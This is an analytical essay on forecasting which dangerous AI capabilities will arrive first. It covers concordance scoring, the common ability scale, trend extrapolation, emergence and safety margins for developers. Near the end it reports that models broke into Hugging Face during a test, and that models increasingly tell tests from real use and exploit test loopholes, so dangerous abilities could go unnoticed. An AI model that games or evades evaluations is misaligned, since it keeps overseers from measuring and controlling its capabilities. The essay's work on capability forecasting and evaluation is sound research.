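The web is full of persuasive writing, and advertisers would pay for more, but someone has to ask people whether it persuaded them. Success in hacking contests can be checked automatically, because a contestant finds a hidden string of text only by breaking in. However, the best attackers keep their methods secret, and AI companies had reasons not to sell a hacking tool. Papers on AI research leave out most failed experiments, and testing a new idea requires a training run. In biology, a model can easily give advice, but a person has to do the lab work, and it may take weeks to find out that an experiment has failed.

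The predicted order is therefore persuasion, hacking, AI research, biology. This comparison counts persuasion as having arrived when a model did better than ordinary people paid to persuade, and hacking when AI broke into a real company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, met the persuasion standard, and OpenAI's models met the hacking standard in July 2026. The standard for AI research is a new idea that works, and the standard for biology is clear practical help to novices in a laboratory. No public test has shown either yet. That leaves five comparable pairs, all in the predicted order, which gives a concordance index of 1. A random order would have a 1 in 12 chance of doing as well.

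The perfect score doesn't survive a change of standards.

| Standard for persuasion | Standard for biology | Pairs in the right order | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| beats ordinary paid persuaders | helps novices in a laboratory | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| beats ordinary paid persuaders | matches top virologists in an exam | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| beats the best human persuaders | helps novices in a laboratory | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
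| beats the best human persuaders | matches top virologists in an exam | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The totals are also sensitive to the choice of columns. Biology comes last whichever column the forecaster leaves out, but persuasion and hacking tie if either data or demand is dropped, and hacking and AI research tie if either checkability or running cost is dropped. Hindsight is a worse problem. Anyone choosing the columns in 2026 knows that mathematics came early and housework late, and checkability and physical work are included for that reason. An economist in 2022 might have scored the dangers on routineness and creativity instead.

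The method is more useful for separating two standards for the same danger, such as passing a virology exam and giving practical help with a weapon. The exam has an answer key and needs no laboratory, so it would score about 8, level with hacking and far above practical help. A forecaster using these scores would have correctly expected AI to pass the exam long before it was much use in a laboratory. Most of the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed had predicted that AI would pass the exam only after 2030. This comparison also involves hindsight, but it doesn't depend on a one-point difference in scores.

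AI models can do this kind of reasoning too, with the same weakness. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions and tested six models on advances from after their training data ended. GPT-5.4, the best model at identifying methods, picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

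All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. Part of this error comes from the design, because the date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who reasonably allowed for later dates would also be too late on average. The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen are harder to explain this way. A model or a person can identify how something might be done and still predict poorly whether anyone will do it soon.

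### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Examiners have long compared students who sat different papers by using the students who sat both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI. They give each model one number for its ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

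When ability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the formula fits the real scores as closely as possible, here 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their tests.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same formula, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

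A benchmark's slope determines how long it takes to go from hard to easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

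Suppose we want to forecast when AI models will be able to do a dangerous task. The best model's score is 150 and rises by 15 points a year, and the task has a difficulty of 180 and a steepness of 0.1.

| Years from now | Ability | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 5% |
| 1 | 165 | 18% |
| 2 | 180 | 50% |
| 3 | 195 | 82% |

If the true difficulty is 195, success reaches 50% in three years instead of two, which is enough of an error to change the order. Suppose a second task has a difficulty of 190, which the best model reaches in two years and eight months. The forecaster expects the first task to arrive eight months before the second, but it arrives four months after it.

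Difficulty estimates can easily be off by 15 points for tasks that models almost always fail. With a steepness of 0.1, a score of 1% implies a difficulty about 14 points higher than a score of 4% does. On a test with 100 questions, three lucky answers would bring the forecast forward by 11 months. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. The tasks that most worry safety teams are usually ones that no model can do yet, and the method is least precise for those tasks.

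Requiring higher reliability can also reverse the order. If the task at 180 has a gentle slope of 0.05 and the task at 190 has a steep slope of 0.2, models still reach 50% on the first task eight months sooner. But they take about 3.8 years to reach 80% on it, compared with 3.1 years for the second.

The scale fits ordinary benchmarks fairly well. For those with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. A model's ability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its METR time horizon. But Ho and colleagues found that extending a straight line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models were just arriving.

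*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on such a scale depends on the assumptions used to build it, as with IQ, so ten points near the top may not represent the same amount of ability as ten near the bottom. This is a serious problem for forecasting dates, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. It matters less for forecasting order, because stretching the scale moves models and tasks together. A model that has passed task A but not task B on one version of the scale has done the same on every version.

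### Whether every model finds the same things hard

A single ability score works only if the order of difficulty of tasks is roughly the same for all models. If one company's models learned biology before hacking and another's learned hacking before biology, no single ranking of tasks by difficulty would fit both.

The best evidence for a shared order comes from Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They had language models rate how much each of 19,535 test questions required various mental abilities, which they grouped into eight. They estimated how much of each ability a system had from its right and wrong answers. The six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had very similar profiles, with much more variation between abilities than between systems. They were strongest in factual memory,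 language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions and in reasoning about objects.

Some of this agreement may come from the rating method. Prunty and colleagues defined the levels of demand separately for each ability, so a "level 2" question about objects may be harder than a "level 2" question about language, which would make all six systems look weak on objects. The systems are also similar products from two companies. None of the questions tested a dangerous skill. The newest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had improved far more in planning than in language, so the gaps between abilities can close quickly.

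Different benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two tested different kinds of skill. These figures probably overstate the correlation among current models, because some of the benchmarks include models released years apart, and a 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost anything.

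Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number doesn't capture. One general factor explained about half the variation in scores. A second, much smaller factor was barely distinguishable from noise, but it picked out Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The essay suggests that the general factor may reflect either one underlying ability that improves everything at once or separate skills that companies pay to improve at the same time.

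Later events fit the second explanation better. About a year after the essay described Claude as relatively weak at mathematics, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof. One case can't settle the matter, since general ability also rose a great deal that year. But if companies can choose which weakness to fix, the order of dangerous capabilities will depend partly on decisions that outsiders can't see.

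The single scale did worse on a harder test, which was predicting hacking ability. OpenAI's flagship model rose on the general index from 156.5 with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to 158.7 with GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, close to the usual rate of 14 points a year. Yet AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

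Epoch AI has since combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. A separate index for each danger would show such jumps, but each index has its own units, so forecasters would lose the common scale meant to show which danger is closer. A general index can also miss specialised systems. Epoch AI warns that a model may score low overall but be very capable in its own field, and a model built for biology could be dangerous without being good at much else.

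### Extending trends

The simplest method is to draw a line through past results and continue it. The survey by Binksmith and colleagues is a good test of how such forecasts do over one year, although respondents could use any method they liked. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. Four of the benchmarks use percentages:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
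|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were off by about 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no progress would have been off by 40, so the respondents knew a lot about how fast scores would rise.

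The respondents showed less knowledge of the order. Ranking the benchmarks by their forecast scores puts five of six pairs in the right order, but so does ranking them by their starting scores. Ranking them by how much they were expected to improve gets three of six right, no better than chance. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores. Measuring the expected improvement from those higher scores gets five of six right. With only four benchmarks, the choice of starting scores can change whether the respondents seem to have known the order.

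Epoch AI suspects that the forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because some people reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. But extending a trend can also go wrong. Many respondents expected the revenue of leading AI companies to grow two- or threefold, as it had before. It grew almost fivefold, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the actual $30.4 billion.

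METR's time horizon looks better suited to comparing dangers because it measures every field in the same unit, hours of expert work. Time horizons have grown at similar rates across the domains METR has measured. If the rates were exactly equal, the order of the domains would never change, and forecasters would only have to measure today's levels.

Small differences in growth rate make the order much harder to forecast. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks in one field, with the length doubling every eight months, and one-hour tasks in another, with the length doubling every four months. The second field catches up in 16 months. If its doubling time is really six months, catching up takes four years.

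Growth rates also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including METR's, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

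The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule one out. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratories had not focused their training on that kind of problem. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. If the acceleration was limited to checkable tasks, a forecaster who extended every trend from early 2024 would have got the order wrong as well as the dates. Knowing about reinforcement learning and automatic checks would have helped that forecaster more than fitting a better curve.

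### The dispute over sudden jumps

Extending a trend is no use if one model can't do a task at all and the next does it competently. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the small models' scores.

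Researchers at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets a five-digit answer right only 8% of the time, but if its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly.

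This makes forecasting possible in principle, since somebody who measures accuracy on individual digits can see the improvement coming. But when harm requires every step to succeed, the danger can still jump even though the underlying skill has grown steadily. An intruder who gets nine of ten steps right is still outside the network, and a recipe with one wrong step may produce nothing. Testers therefore need to score both the whole attack and its parts.

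Some abilities jump even when the measure gives partial credit. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* studied how models learn to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model that has read "blue lamp" earlier in a text learns to expect "lamp" the next time it reads "blue". The study measured, on a continuous scale, how much repetition improved a model's predictions. In Pythia, a family of public models, the improvement was almost zero after about one billion tokens of training and very large at the next saved checkpoint, after about two billion. Overall prediction error falls smoothly through training and shows little sign of such a jump.

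The study then tried to predict when the change would come. It trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values, and recorded when each formed a simpler mechanism that looks back at the previous word. This mechanism forms before the full ability, and when it appeared predicted the order in which the models gained that ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). It gave about 975 training steps of warning, or 15% of the run. The models' prediction error ranked them equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

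However, all 30 models gained the ability fairly close together, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster who guessed the midpoint for every model would have been off by at most 875 steps. The early-warning method was still much more precise, and it passed its blind tests.

Two of its failures are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. First, in an artificial language designed so that looking back at the previous word was useful for another reason, the early mechanism appeared in all ten models that could not gain the full ability, so every alarm was false. Requiring a second signal fixed this. Programming skill could mislead people in the same way, because companies train AI systems to program for ordinary reasons and the skill needn't lead to an attack. Second, the fixed warning time no longer held when the training settings changed, although the early mechanism still appeared at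 a roughly constant fraction of the time to the full ability, about 84%.

The study shows that someone who knows the internal steps towards an ability can sometimes predict when it will suddenly improve. It covers only one harmless ability in tiny models, and only the timing within a single training run. It can't show whether hacking or biology skills will come first, and no one has found comparable steps for either.

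### Adapting instead of predicting

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* proposes giving up on this kind of forecast. Narayanan would rather have society adapt to technology that it knows is coming. He thinks there is time to do this because new technology spreads slowly, though he complains that people often waste that time.

That is good advice for jobs and driverless taxis, where the effects grow with the number of users. But misuse can start with a single user, when a product has barely begun to spread by economists' standards. Suppose a dangerous tool has 10,000 users, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it for an attack. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is 63%.

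In hacking, the time to adapt is also short. AISI describes the lag between the best restricted models and the best downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from an earlier six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Defenders may not be able to repair every hospital's software in six months, which is far less than the forty years it took to rebuild factories around electric motors.

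Narayanan's view still has some support. Polls in June and September 2026 detected no rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that a more capable model doesn't immediately cause widespread harm. But the polls covered only a few months, and a survey of individuals could easily miss a serious attack on a power company. Stewart describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic's Mythos appeared, so defenders, at least, had adopted the new ability within months.

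Narayanan's argument fits biology better. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and novices with AI models struggled even when researchers provided the laboratory. These obstacles give governments time to act, for example by checking who orders dangerous genetic material. But a skilled group may already have what novices lack, so governments would have the least time to stop the people most able to cause harm.

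Adapting also requires some forecast, because a government has to choose whether to spend its next budget on repairing software or stockpiling vaccines. Narayanan would prepare for technology that is surely coming, but he would first have to predict which technologies those are.

### Planning when the order is uncertain

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, people may get hurt in the meantime. Developers face the same dilemma with every dangerous capability, and it is worse when they can't reliably forecast the order in which those capabilities will arrive.

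The safest response is to test for every danger at each release, including those that seem far away, and a forecast can guide how much effort each one gets. A developer might run a quick set of hacking, biology, persuasion and research tests on every model, then spend more on whichever danger seems closest or has changed most since the last release. Dropping a category because it seems distant saves little money and removes the data that would show if the forecast was wrong.

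Testing at release can also be too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and they included an unreleased one. Developers therefore need to start testing during training, before they give a model tools or internet access, and to keep the tests properly isolated.

Developers also need a safety margin so that they act before a model reaches the dangerous level. The formula for the common scale shows roughly how large the margin has to be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a task half the time, the steepness is 0.1, and ability rises by 15 points a year. If the developer tests every six months, ability can rise 7.5 points between tests. Better tools and instructions might add another 5 points after a test. The developer then has to act 12.5 points early, when the success rate is 22%. If ability rose twice as fast, the developer would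 have to act at 12%.

Even a low score may not be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Companies tightened their biology safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer show the models were safe, and they could do so without knowing whether dangerous biology abilities would arrive before hacking abilities.

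Wide margins require strict safeguards, which also block biologists and security researchers who have good reasons to ask. A company that runs its own model can start with a wide margin and relax it as evidence comes in. A developer who plans to publish the weights can't adjust the margin after release, so it needs to be wider from the start, with room for tools people invent later.
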